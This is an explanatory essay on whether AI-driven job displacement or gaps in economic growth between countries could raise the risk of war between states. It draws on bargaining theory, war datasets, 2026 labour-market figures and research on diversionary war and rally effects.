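# Could AI-driven economic disruption raise the risk of war between states?

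## How wars between states begin and how they are counted

An interstate war is sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more states. Such wars are rare and scholars disagree about what causes them, but many theories include economic causes, such as a slump at home or the rapid rise of a rival. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause both. Companies may use it to do work that people now do, so many workers may lose their jobs or never get hired, which economists call displacement. Some countries may also gain far more from AI than others, which would create a growth gap, a lasting difference in their economic growth rates.

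Job displacement could raise the risk of war only through domestic politics. A government in trouble might seek a dispute with another country, or angry voters might reward leaders who do. A growth gap could raise the risk by shifting the balance of power, because a country that grows much faster than its rival can eventually buy a stronger military, and the rival can see this coming.

### Counting wars and disputes

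Most statistical work on wars between states uses lists from the Correlates of War Project, which the political scientist J. David Singer and the historian Melvin Small began. Sarkees sets out the project's rules in *The COW Typology of War*. To count as a war, a conflict must involve sustained combat between organized armed forces and cause at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. It is an interstate war if states fight on both sides, and a state counts as a participant once it has lost 100 people or sent 1,000 troops into combat. The death count includes soldiers who die later of wounds, or of disease caught in the war zone, but excludes civilians. The figures are less exact than the 1,000-death threshold suggests. Where records give only a combined total of killed and wounded, for example, the coders assume three wounded for every soldier killed.

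States threaten each other and stop short of war far more often than they go to war. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, including warnings to attack and naval shows of strength. The University of Alabama's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!* includes the Sudetenland crisis of 1938 and the Berlin Blockade among its examples, and warns researchers against studying only the disputes in which soldiers died.

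Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996) counted over 2,000 militarized disputes between 1816 and 1992. The Correlates of War project lists 95 interstate wars for the longer period from 1816 to 2007, or about one new war every two years worldwide. Disputes therefore outnumber wars by more than twenty to one. Great-power wars, in which major military powers fight on opposing sides, are rarer still. Examples include the Crimean War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. Since 1945 the main candidate is the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other.

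A list of 95 wars is too short for us to distinguish a modest effect of recessions on war from no effect. Suppose that a typical country spends a fifth of its years in recession. If recessions had no effect, we would expect the state that started the fighting to be in recession in about 19 of the 95 wars. If recessions raised the risk by a quarter, we would expect about 23. Chance alone often shifts a count like this by four in either direction. There are too few great-power wars for this kind of test, so arguments about them have to rest on theory and on close reading of a few cases.

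The lists also contain mistakes. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) applies the project's own criteria to its 95 wars and concludes that more than 30% needed a correction to at least one basic entry: whether the war took place, who fought, who started it or how it ended. Errors about who started a war matter a good deal when testing whether troubled governments start wars. The dispute data have similar problems. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* (Gibler, Miller and Little) reports major changes to 34% of the data and finds that the corrections affected several influential studies.

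Researchers often study disputes instead of wars because there are enough disputes to analyze statistically, but their findings may not apply to wars. For example, a government with domestic problems might send warships past a disputed island more often than other governments do, yet be no more willing to fight.

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records begin in 1946. The list in OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) includes the war between Russia and Ukraine, the clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, and the American and British fight with Yemen's Houthis. Not all eight count as wars by the Correlates of War standard, because the Uppsala program counts a conflict from 25 battle deaths in a year. Of the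 65 conflicts of all kinds that involved a state in 2025, 13 passed 1,000 deaths, and Russia's war with Ukraine alone accounted for about 62% of battle deaths worldwide. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, links the rise partly to dormant border conflicts that turned violent, and sees it continuing in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran. Older statistical studies could not use these recent cases, and the interstate list in the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816*, still ends in 2007.

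### Why states usually settle

Most disputes end without war, as one would expect if war is destructive. It is harder to explain why any end in war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave the account that most later work builds on. Both sides know beforehand that they will lose lives and money by fighting. They could avoid those losses by agreeing in advance to something like the division of territory or influence that the war would produce. Showing that one side expected to gain is therefore not enough to explain a war; an explanation also has to show what stopped the two sides from reaching such an agreement.

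In a simple example, two states, A and B, disagree over a piece of territory. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it and B has a 40% chance, and fighting costs each side the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50% of that value to A and 40 − 10 = 30% to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50%, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 30%, so both prefer a split that gives A between 50% and 70% to war. Political scientists call this set of splits the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs, as shares of the prize's value, are cA and cB, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB.

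The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, here 20 points, and does not depend on the balance of power. If A grew stronger and its chance of winning rose to 80%, the range would move to between 70% and 90% but stay just as wide. A would get better terms, and there would still be terms that both sides preferred to fighting. People who argue that a fast-growing state is dangerous simply because it is growing fast tend to overlook this. Lowering the costs of fighting does narrow the range. With A's chance of winning at the original 60%, costs of 2% each would leave only splits between 58% and 62%. Costs in the model are relative to the stakes, so a state with little to gain from victory has a high cost even if it expects few casualties.

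Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. The two sides must be able to divide the prize, or to make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. And leaders must not be risk-seeking, meaning that they would not prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half of it. Fearon thought that few leaders, possibly including Hitler, had ever failed this last condition. It may fail more often than that, because a leader who expects to lose office anyway has less to fear from a bad outcome and so may take the gamble (a pattern known as gambling for resurrection).

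### How bargaining fails

One obstacle is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and its own willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose that A still puts its chance of winning at 60%, while B, which has a weapon A knows nothing about, puts its own at 70%. A will not take less than 50% of the prize and B will not take less than 60%, so no split satisfies both. The range disappears whenever the two sides' combined overconfidence (here 30 points, because their estimates add up to 130%) exceeds their combined costs (here 20 points).

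If B tells A about the weapon, A has little reason to believe it, because B would want A to believe in such a weapon whether or not it existed. Demonstrating the weapon might let A prepare a defence. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies than Russia did, but could not prove it without revealing how it planned to fight.

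Uncertainty about the other side's costs can be just as dangerous, even if both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10% or 30% of the prize. A can demand 70%, which B will accept in either case, or 90%, which B will accept only if its costs are 30%. If A thinks the higher costs are more likely than not, the larger demand has the better expected outcome, so A makes it despite the risk of war. A country in an economic crisis could easily look like an opponent with high costs.

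It is less clear how often information of this kind causes wars. Fearon reasoned that if it mattered a lot, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggested that errors of judgment might explain disagreements about strength better than secret information does.

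Commitment problems can arise even when both sides are fully informed. A settlement fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. If A is about to become much stronger, it can promise B generous terms now, but nothing will oblige it to keep them once it is stronger. B may then prefer to fight while its chances are still good, if the coming shift is large enough compared with the losses war would bring. B may prefer this even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because the declining state, in Fearon's words, "fears the peace it will have to accept".

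An advantage to striking first creates the same kind of problem. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 45% chance if B does. A now needs at least 65% of the prize to refrain from attacking, but B will refrain only if A gets less than 55%. Land can also cause this problem when it would strengthen whoever holds it. Finland refused to give up a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

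In principle, a prize that cannot be divided would also rule out a settlement, but Fearon doubted that this explains much. States can pay each other, as the United States did for Alaska and Louisiana, or trade one issue against another. When leaders say that something cannot be divided, it is often because their own public would not accept it. *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, adds another explanation, the costs of peace. If each side had to spend 15% of the prize on arms to keep the peace, and a war costing 10% would end that need, both might choose war.

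Leaders have interests of their own, which the argument so far ignores by treating each country as one person. Fearon called explanations based on these interests "very important empirically" but left them aside. His arithmetic is still useful for them. If A's leader in the first example bore none of the cost of war, the leader would hold out for 60% of the prize instead of 50%. Splits between 60% and 70% would still be acceptable to both sides, because B wants to avoid its own losses. The range disappears only if the leader also gains something from fighting that is worth more than B's cost of war, here 10% of the prize. With a personal gain worth 15% of the prize, for example, A's leader would refuse anything below 75%, and B would concede at most 70%.

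Job displacement would raise the risk of war mainly through this last problem, by giving leaders a private reason to fight or by making compromise too unpopular for them to accept. Given the arithmetic, either effect would have to be fairly strong to lead to war. Mass job loss does not by itself change who would win a war or make promises harder to keep, but it could mislead a rival into thinking that a country in turmoil will back down.

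A growth gap could raise the risk of war mainly through commitment problems, which private information makes worse. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's scheme to a period in which AI automates research. A country that fell behind might decide its best option was to fight before its rival became too strong, and governments would probably know less about each other's strength as technology changed faster. The essay also suggests that a dictator who could rule with AI instead of human supporters would lose one check on starting an unpopular war, so leaders' private interests can be a problem with a growth gap as well as with displacement. These arguments are theoretical, and the size of the effects depends on how fast and how visibly power shifts.

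### Why a downturn before a war may not be its cause

Even a strong correlation between bad economic years and later wars or disputes could mislead, because the expectation of war damages an economy before any fighting starts. Investors move their money out, firms put off building factories, trade with the likely enemy shrinks and the government calls workers into the army. The slump then appears before the war in the data, even though the expectation of war caused the slump.

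An invented example of 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year each) shows how large the error can be. In 100 of those years, the country has serious tension with a neighbour. Tension scares investors, so downturns occur in 40 of the 100 tense years, compared with 90 of the 900 calm years. War breaks out in one in ten tense years, whether or not there is a downturn, and never in a calm year. The 130 downturn years therefore contain 4 wars, a rate of about 3%, and the other 870 years contain 6, a rate of about 0.7%. War is more than four times as common in downturn years, even though the downturns caused none of the wars.

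The error can also hide a real link between hardship and conflict, because a government arming for war may spend so much that output and employment rise. Comparing this year's wars with last year's economy does not solve the problem, since investors and governments may see a war coming more than a year ahead. Better evidence comes from economic shocks (sudden changes in output, prices or employment) whose causes are unrelated to the dispute, such as a drought or a swing in the world price of a country's main export.

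Differences in growth between states raise the same difficulty. A government that expects to fight a rival may cut off the rival's access to its markets and technology. The rival's growth then slows partly because of the hostility that the slowdown seems to cause.

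## What economic disruption AI could cause

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in any country, and no major power had used it to pull far ahead of the others economically. The signs of disruption were smaller and open to dispute. Most detailed figures come from the United States, where companies have spent the most on AI.

### The American labour market

The United States has an estimated 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number at about 31.9 million and the expected number at 33.4 million, a shortfall of 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about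 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

The researchers caution that AI may not be the whole cause. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and have since been reversing that, and higher interest rates also discourage hiring. The decline since April 2023 also covers a period when ChatGPT was only a few months old, which seems early for AI to have replaced much office work. A comparison between industries is better evidence that AI plays some part. In industries where companies use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the whole economy it hardly changed.

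Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, describes his evidence. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. Unemployment also had not risen more among workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Anthropic's model, Claude, to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

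These two findings conflict less than they seem to. American statisticians classify unemployed people by the last job they held, so a graduate who has never worked does not count as an unemployed programmer or paralegal. Employers could therefore stop hiring beginners without raising the unemployment rate in the exposed occupations. Stanford researchers looked at employment instead and found a 16% relative decline among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, according to *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Tawil, 2026). The effect on the national unemployment rate would also be small, because the American labour force is about 170 million people. Even if all 1.5 million people without these jobs were looking for work, the rate would be less than one percentage point higher.

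Newer figures are weaker, though not alarming. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add about 90,000 jobs that month, and that the government lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Unemployment still fell, to 4%, because the labour force shrank by 178,000. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points out that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which is enough to keep unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore partly due to there being few new workers, and is weaker evidence of strong demand for labour than it used to be.

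Workers without degrees seem to be doing comparatively well. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) cites another Burning Glass analysis, which found that these workers may have their best job market in years. If AI is displacing anyone so far, it is mostly young people who expected office careers, and their political reaction may differ from that of the factory workers who lost jobs to imports.

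### Growth, productivity and the workers' share

U.S. output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). One fast quarter is weak evidence of a trend, since quarterly growth has ranged from 0.1% to 4.3% since the start of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

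AI's clearest contribution to economic growth so far comes from investment by the companies building it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports from the government's first estimate that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. These figures overstate the boost to growth because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so buying an imported chip adds nothing to American GDP. Data centres also crowded out home building, which shrank.

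US output per hour of work rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the 1940s, but growth should be unusually fast if companies were already using AI to replace a lot of labour. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it expresses a single quarter's growth as an annual rate. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that even the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

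Workers are receiving a smaller share of US income, as one would expect if machines were doing more of the work. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). A narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since 1947 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). But AI cannot explain most of this decline, because most of the fall since 2000 came before companies had generative AI. The narrower measure was 66.2% in 1960 and 63.9% in 2000, and has been mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026).

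### Why forecasters disagree

Tawil sorts forecasters into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. The "patient" expect the same kind of change to take several decades or longer. The "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. Each group can find support in the American figures. The alarmed see the missing entry-level jobs as an early sign of wider losses, because companies can stop hiring long before they are willing to dismiss experienced staff. The patient can point to ordinary productivity growth, and the excited to the 4.4 million jobs added elsewhere. The excited can also argue that the official figures miss some new work, because standard labour statistics struggle to capture jobs that emerge from new technologies, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* explains.

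Part of the disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to do whole jobs, and tests from early 2026 gave very different impressions. On GDPval, an OpenAI test of realistic office tasks that take professionals about seven hours on average, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than a person's 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take people several days, the best system matched human quality on only 4.17% of projects. Developers have released much stronger models since then, which weakens the case of those who doubted that AI would be able to do whole jobs soon.

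Their doubts about adoption have held up better. A company may have its data scattered across dozens of old systems, and doctors and lawyers need licences that AI systems don't have. Where errors are expensive, someone may have to check all of an AI's work even if it is right 99% of the time. Factory owners took more than forty years to make the most of electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. AI might spread faster, particularly if it can do some of the reorganizing, but the productivity figures don't yet show that happening on a large scale.

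Forecasters also disagree about whether new work will replace the old. If AI halves the labour needed to draft a contract, and clients order twice as many contracts because they are cheaper, the number of jobs stays the same. If clients order only 50% more, a quarter of the jobs disappear. Tawil thinks that demand for healthcare, education and software could grow a lot, but doubts that companies would go to court twice as often if lawyers cost half as much. People can also spend the money they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. Alarmed forecasters reply that AI may soon be able to do those jobs too, and that a paralegal cannot quickly retrain as a nurse.

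### Gaps between countries

A few American companies dominate the production of AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their worldwide sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The sample covers only part of the world's capacity, and owners may hide some machines. American companies also make the strongest models, although Chinese developers trail them by only months.

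A country can use AI widely without building the best models. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* ranked the United States 24th by the share of working-age people who used generative AI, behind much smaller countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. It estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the global North used such tools in late 2025, compared with 14% in the global South. Tawil notes that China has taken steps to spread AI through its manufacturing. Industrial use like this may matter more for growth than how many people use chatbots.

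International organizations expect the gains from AI to be unequal between countries. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Cerutti and colleagues modelled each economy's exposure to AI, readiness to use it and access to the necessary technology. They found that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned that AI could reverse poorer countries' long progress in catching up with richer ones.

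Both sets of estimates mainly compare rich countries with poor ones. A growth gap between those groups matters for development, and perhaps for conflict within poor countries, but the gap most relevant to a great-power war would be between near-equals, such as the United States and China. Neither set is evidence that such a gap will open. Rich countries also have more office work for AI to disrupt, so the same country could both gain the most from AI and have the most displaced workers.

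### Three scenarios

**Slow displacement with modest growth.** AI changes work over decades, unemployment stays within its usual range and no major economy grows much faster than it does now. This would require companies to keep adopting AI slowly, or new jobs to appear about as fast as old ones vanish. The patient group expects something like this, and so do many economists. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Eleven million people over ten years is well under 1% of the labour force each year. Many of them would still have a hard time, since only about one in seven could move into growing work with little or no retraining.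 Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, cites a similar finding from the International Labour Organization that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but that most of those jobs are likelier to change than to disappear.

In a **rapid displacement** scenario, unemployment in one or more major countries rises to between 10% and 20% within about five years and stays high. The numbers come from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment this much within one to five years and eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In the United States, that would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more unemployed people than in late 2026. McKinsey's estimate involves a similar number of people, but they have a decade to move into other available jobs. American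 unemployment peaked at 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and at about 25% in the Great Depression.

Rapid displacement would happen only if AI could do most white-collar tasks, employers adopted it quickly, and displaced workers found few new openings. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, has warned of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". RAISE US's partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*), so the companies that may cause the problem are helping to pay for preparations. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that people could concentrate on the parts of their jobs that AI can't do and produce far more, but a month later he suggested that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology.

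In a recession, output and tax revenue fall along with employment. If AI rapidly replaces workers, output can rise even as they lose their jobs, so the government could afford to compensate them if it can tax the owners of the AI systems. Past recessions are therefore an imperfect guide to how governments and voters would behave.

AI could make one major power's economy grow much faster than a rival's for several years. If two economies start at the same size and grow at yearly rates g and h, the first is ((1 + g) / (1 + h))^t times as large as the second after t years. The table shows this ratio when the slower economy grows at 3% a year.

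| Growth rate of the faster economy | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.93 |
| 30% | 2.01 | 3.20 | 10.3 |

At 5% growth, the faster economy would take about 36 years to become twice as large as its rival. At 10% it would take between ten and eleven years, and at 30% only three, which is less time than many governments take to develop a new warship or fighter aircraft. If the faster economy started at two-thirds the size of its rival, it would overtake it in about six years at 10% growth and in under two at 30%.

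China's economy grew at close to 10% a year for three decades after 1980, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. No large economy has ever sustained 30%, but some argue that AI could make it possible. Economies normally cannot add workers much faster than their populations grow. If AI could do nearly all work, including research and the design of factories and robots, a country could add workers as fast as it could build computers and machines, and use the extra output to build more. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed this argument and nine objections to it, such as regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that growth about ten times faster than today's was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted. Academic economists in a survey that Tawil cites expect much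 better AI by 2030 but no dramatic change in the economy.

Fast growth alone would not create a growth gap, because the rival might grow fast too. Suppose two economies of equal size are growing at 3% a year, and the leader jumps to 30% before its rival does. If the rival follows a year later, the leader's economy stays about 1.26 times as large. A two-year delay would make it about 1.6 times as large, and a six-month delay only 1.12 times. The leader would have to stay ahead for about three years to become twice its rival's size. A lead of a few months in AI models would not be enough to create a large gap unless something else kept the rival from catching up. For example, the rival might lack advanced chips or electricity, or the leader might keep its best systems secret and use them to improve its AI even faster.

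The scenarios can also follow one another or overlap. A technical breakthrough might turn slow adoption into rapid displacement. AI good enough to produce 30% growth would probably displace many workers in the country that had it, and its government could then face angry voters just as its rivals began to fear the country's growing strength.

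## What a leader in trouble could gain from a conflict abroad

If many people lost their jobs to AI, they might blame the government, and its leader might look abroad for a way to win them back. Political scientists use the term "diversionary war" for a conflict that a leader starts to gain support or to distract people from trouble at home. In theory, a leader who is in danger of losing office because people are discontented picks a quarrel with another country or makes an existing one worse. People then put their complaints aside and unite against the foreign enemy, and the leader stays in power.

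Any of these steps can fail. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may blame their employers or AI companies more than the government. A leader whose next election is four years away may prefer to wait. People may suspect the leader's motives, or unite against the enemy without thinking any better of the leader.

### From group unity to diversionary war

The idea is old. Shakespeare's Henry IV advises his son to "busy giddy minds with foreign quarrels". In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Georg Simmel argued more generally that conflict with outsiders makes a group more united and centralized. He thought war could be "the last chance for a state ridden with inner antagonisms", and that the state would either overcome them or break up.

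Another sociologist, Lewis Coser, added two conditions in 1956. The group must already have some minimum of unity, and its members must believe that the enemy threatens all of them. Otherwise a foreign conflict deepens the divisions at home. Levy (1988), in *Domestic Politics and War*, complained that researchers who cite Coser often forget these conditions. If AI makes a few people rich while millions lose their careers, a country may not have much unity, and the unemployed may not feel that a distant enemy threatens them.

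Historians have found many wars that seem to fit the theory. Before the war with Japan in 1904, Russia's interior minister reportedly wanted "a short victorious war to stem the tide of revolution". Russia lost, and a revolution followed in 1905. Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 during an economic crisis, and fell from power soon after losing them. Domestic motives can also be more complicated than the theory suggests. In France in 1792, nearly every major faction wanted war, each for its own reasons. In one account of the Russian case, a court faction pushed for expansion in Korea to weaken a rival finance minister, so the aim may have been to win a struggle inside the government rather than to distract the public.

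Early statistical studies mostly found no correlation between unrest at home and conflict abroad. Levy still tentatively sided with the historians, because a simple correlation is a poor test of the theory. If unrest and war occur together, the war may have caused the unrest, since governments at war raise taxes and call up soldiers. Or a neighbour may have attacked because unrest had weakened the country, as Iraq attacked Iran in 1980, soon after Iran's revolution. If there is no correlation, trouble at home might still make leaders of fairly united countries more willing to fight and leaders of deeply divided countries less willing, with the two effects cancelling out in the average. Levy expanded this criticism in *The Diversionary Theory of War* (1989).

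The historical cases have a weakness too, because historians of war start with the wars and so rarely count the leaders in trouble who stayed at peace.

Levy also suggested a leader may be especially willing to fight if the country is both divided at home and losing ground to a rival, because one victory might solve both problems. Some historians believe this combination led Germany to war in 1914. AI could produce the same combination in a country that lost many jobs to automation while a rival's economy pulled ahead.

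### Gambling for resurrection

A leader might gain from entering an international crisis or from winning it. The rally effect is a rise in a leader's approval when the country enters a crisis. It comes at the start, before anyone knows how the crisis will end, and a show of force might be enough to produce it. Gambling for resurrection means risking a conflict in the hope that victory will keep the leader in office. It helps the leader only if the country wins, so it appeals mainly to leaders who are likely to lose office anyway.

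*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) presents the best-known formal model of such gambles. It starts from the problem that a head of government knows much more than voters about whether a foreign intervention is wise. Voters can compensate by judging leaders on results and removing those who do badly. The threat of removal restrains a leader who expects to stay in office, but does little to restrain one who expects to be out soon anyway.

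Suppose that a leader has a 20% chance of staying in office if the country remains at peace. The country would have a 40% chance of winning a conflict. Victory would raise the leader's chance of survival to 60%, and defeat would lower it to 5%. Fighting therefore gives the leader a chance of

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5% = 27%.

A leader who cares only about staying in office will fight, even though the country will probably lose. If the same leader had a 50% chance of staying in office in peacetime, fighting would lower that chance. The table shows how likely victory must be for fighting to improve the leader's chance of staying in office, if that chance remains 60% after victory and 5% after defeat.

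| Leader's chance of survival in peace | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 27% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 60% | 100% |

A popular leader would probably do better than this after either victory or defeat. But even if a leader who starts with a 50% chance of survival would have an 80% chance after victory and 20% after defeat, fighting at the original 40% odds of winning would give only a 44% chance. In this example, job losses that cut a leader's chance of survival from 50% to 35% would not change the decision, while losses that cut it to 20% would reverse it. Slow displacement would seldom put a leader in that much danger, but unemployment of 10% to 20% might.

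*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) showed that political institutions can produce this attitude to risk in leaders who have no unusual taste for danger. In the paper's model, leaders need majority support, so a small change in support matters most near 50%. If 25 senior party members vote on whether a leader stays, and each independently has a 40% chance of voting yes, the leader has about a 15% chance of surviving. If a conflict is equally likely to raise every member's chance of voting yes to 50% or to lower it to 30%, average support does not change, but the leader's chance of surviving rises to about 26% (50% after a good result and about 2% after a bad one). For a leader who starts with 60% support, a gamble of the same size would reduce the chance of surviving from about 85% to about 74%.

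Fearon assumes that leaders are almost never risk-seeking. Goemans and Fey accept that few leaders would seek risk in every situation, but think many would when close to losing office. Their main example is Germany's decision in early 1917 to let its submarines attack all shipping. German leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, but they needed a better peace than they could otherwise get. Germany was already fighting, so the case is better evidence that desperate leaders escalate wars than that they start them.

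A rival can sometimes avoid the war by giving the troubled leader a success without a fight. In the first example, a concession that raised the leader's chance of survival from 20% to 27% would be enough. The rival has to decide whether making the concession would be worse than risking war. Goemans and Fey argue that Britain faced this choice in late 1916 and would not offer Germany terms good enough to make the gamble unnecessary.

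The figure for survival after defeat may be the most important in the example. *Peace at What Price?* finds that leaders credibly linked to the decision to enter a war are significantly more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win it. A leader who starts a war as a diversion is, by definition, linked to that decision. Such a leader also has a reason to keep fighting a losing war, since stopping would mean accepting the blame.

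The appeal of fighting also depends on the opponent. Against a weak opponent with a 20% chance of winning, fighting would give the leader in the example a 49% chance of survival, enough to tempt someone who started at 45%. Against a nuclear-armed great power, victory is less likely and a defeated leader could lose much more than office. Gambling for resurrection therefore gives more reason to expect attacks on weaker states than war between great powers, although a small war can draw in a larger ally.

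### How large rallies are

Early researchers thought that American presidents could count on a rally, a rise in their approval ratings during an international crisis. *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray 2017), a review of the research, reports that by the mid-1990s most published work put the gain at five to seven percentage points. But those researchers chose which crises to study and tended to pick famous ones, which may have become famous partly because the public responded so strongly.

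Later researchers used lists of events that others had compiled for other purposes, and found mostly small rallies or none. Lian and Oneal (1993) looked at every major American deployment of force between 1950 and 1984 that stopped short of combat. The president's approval did not change on average, and even well-publicized deployments during crises added only two or three points. Oneal and Bryan (1995) found an average gain of 1.4 points over 41 crises between 1950 and 1985, including some in which American forces fought. Baker and Oneal (2001) used militarized disputes from 1933 to 1992 and found gains of about 3.5 points for disputes that arose during a crisis while the country was not already at war. They thought a president could not expect more than five points even in the best circumstances.

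For a president with 40% approval, a gain of 3.5 points still leaves a majority dissatisfied, and rallies fade quickly. However, individual crises differ widely from the average. Presidential approval fell after North Korea captured an American ship and its crew, but rose after Cambodia did much the same some years later. A leader who was sure that a crisis would raise approval might be tempted to seek one, but even an experienced politician would find the effect hard to predict.

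Very large rallies followed a few extraordinary events. George W. Bush's approval rose by 39 points after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jimmy Carter's by 26 after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and George H. W. Bush's by about 30 after victory in the 1991 Gulf War. In the first two cases someone else attacked Americans, so they are weak evidence of what a leader would gain by starting a conflict. Baker and Oneal found that presidents consistently gained a lot when they led the country into a full-scale war, but such wars made up only 2% of their cases.

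Large rallies don't guarantee that a leader stays in office either, as Carter and the elder Bush both lost their next elections. Murray concludes that leaders have little reason to create crises for political gain, because small conflicts bring small and unreliable rallies, while large ones can get out of control. Her conclusion applies best to leaders seeking a rally. A leader with a 20% chance of staying in office might still accept those dangers for a chance at victory.

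Most of this evidence comes from the United States, which is far from most of its enemies and often sends forces abroad. A study of Britain from 1948 to 2001 found that rallies were most likely when the country faced an intense and direct threat to its national interest. A study of several countries found that disputes over territory made people identify more strongly with their nation. Leaders with a disputed border may therefore have more to gain than the American averages suggest.

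### Why people rally

The oldest explanation for the rally is patriotism. A foreign threat makes people think of themselves as members of a nation, and they support the president as its representative. Brody and Shapiro doubted this in the 1980s and early 1990s because similar crises produced such different reactions. They thought the explanation lay in what politicians say. When a crisis begins, the president knows far more about it than anyone else, so opposition leaders often stay silent or offer vague support. Journalists in Washington mostly report what politicians say, so the news becomes unusually favourable to the president, and some voters conclude the president is doing well. If opposition leaders criticize the president from the start, there is no rally.

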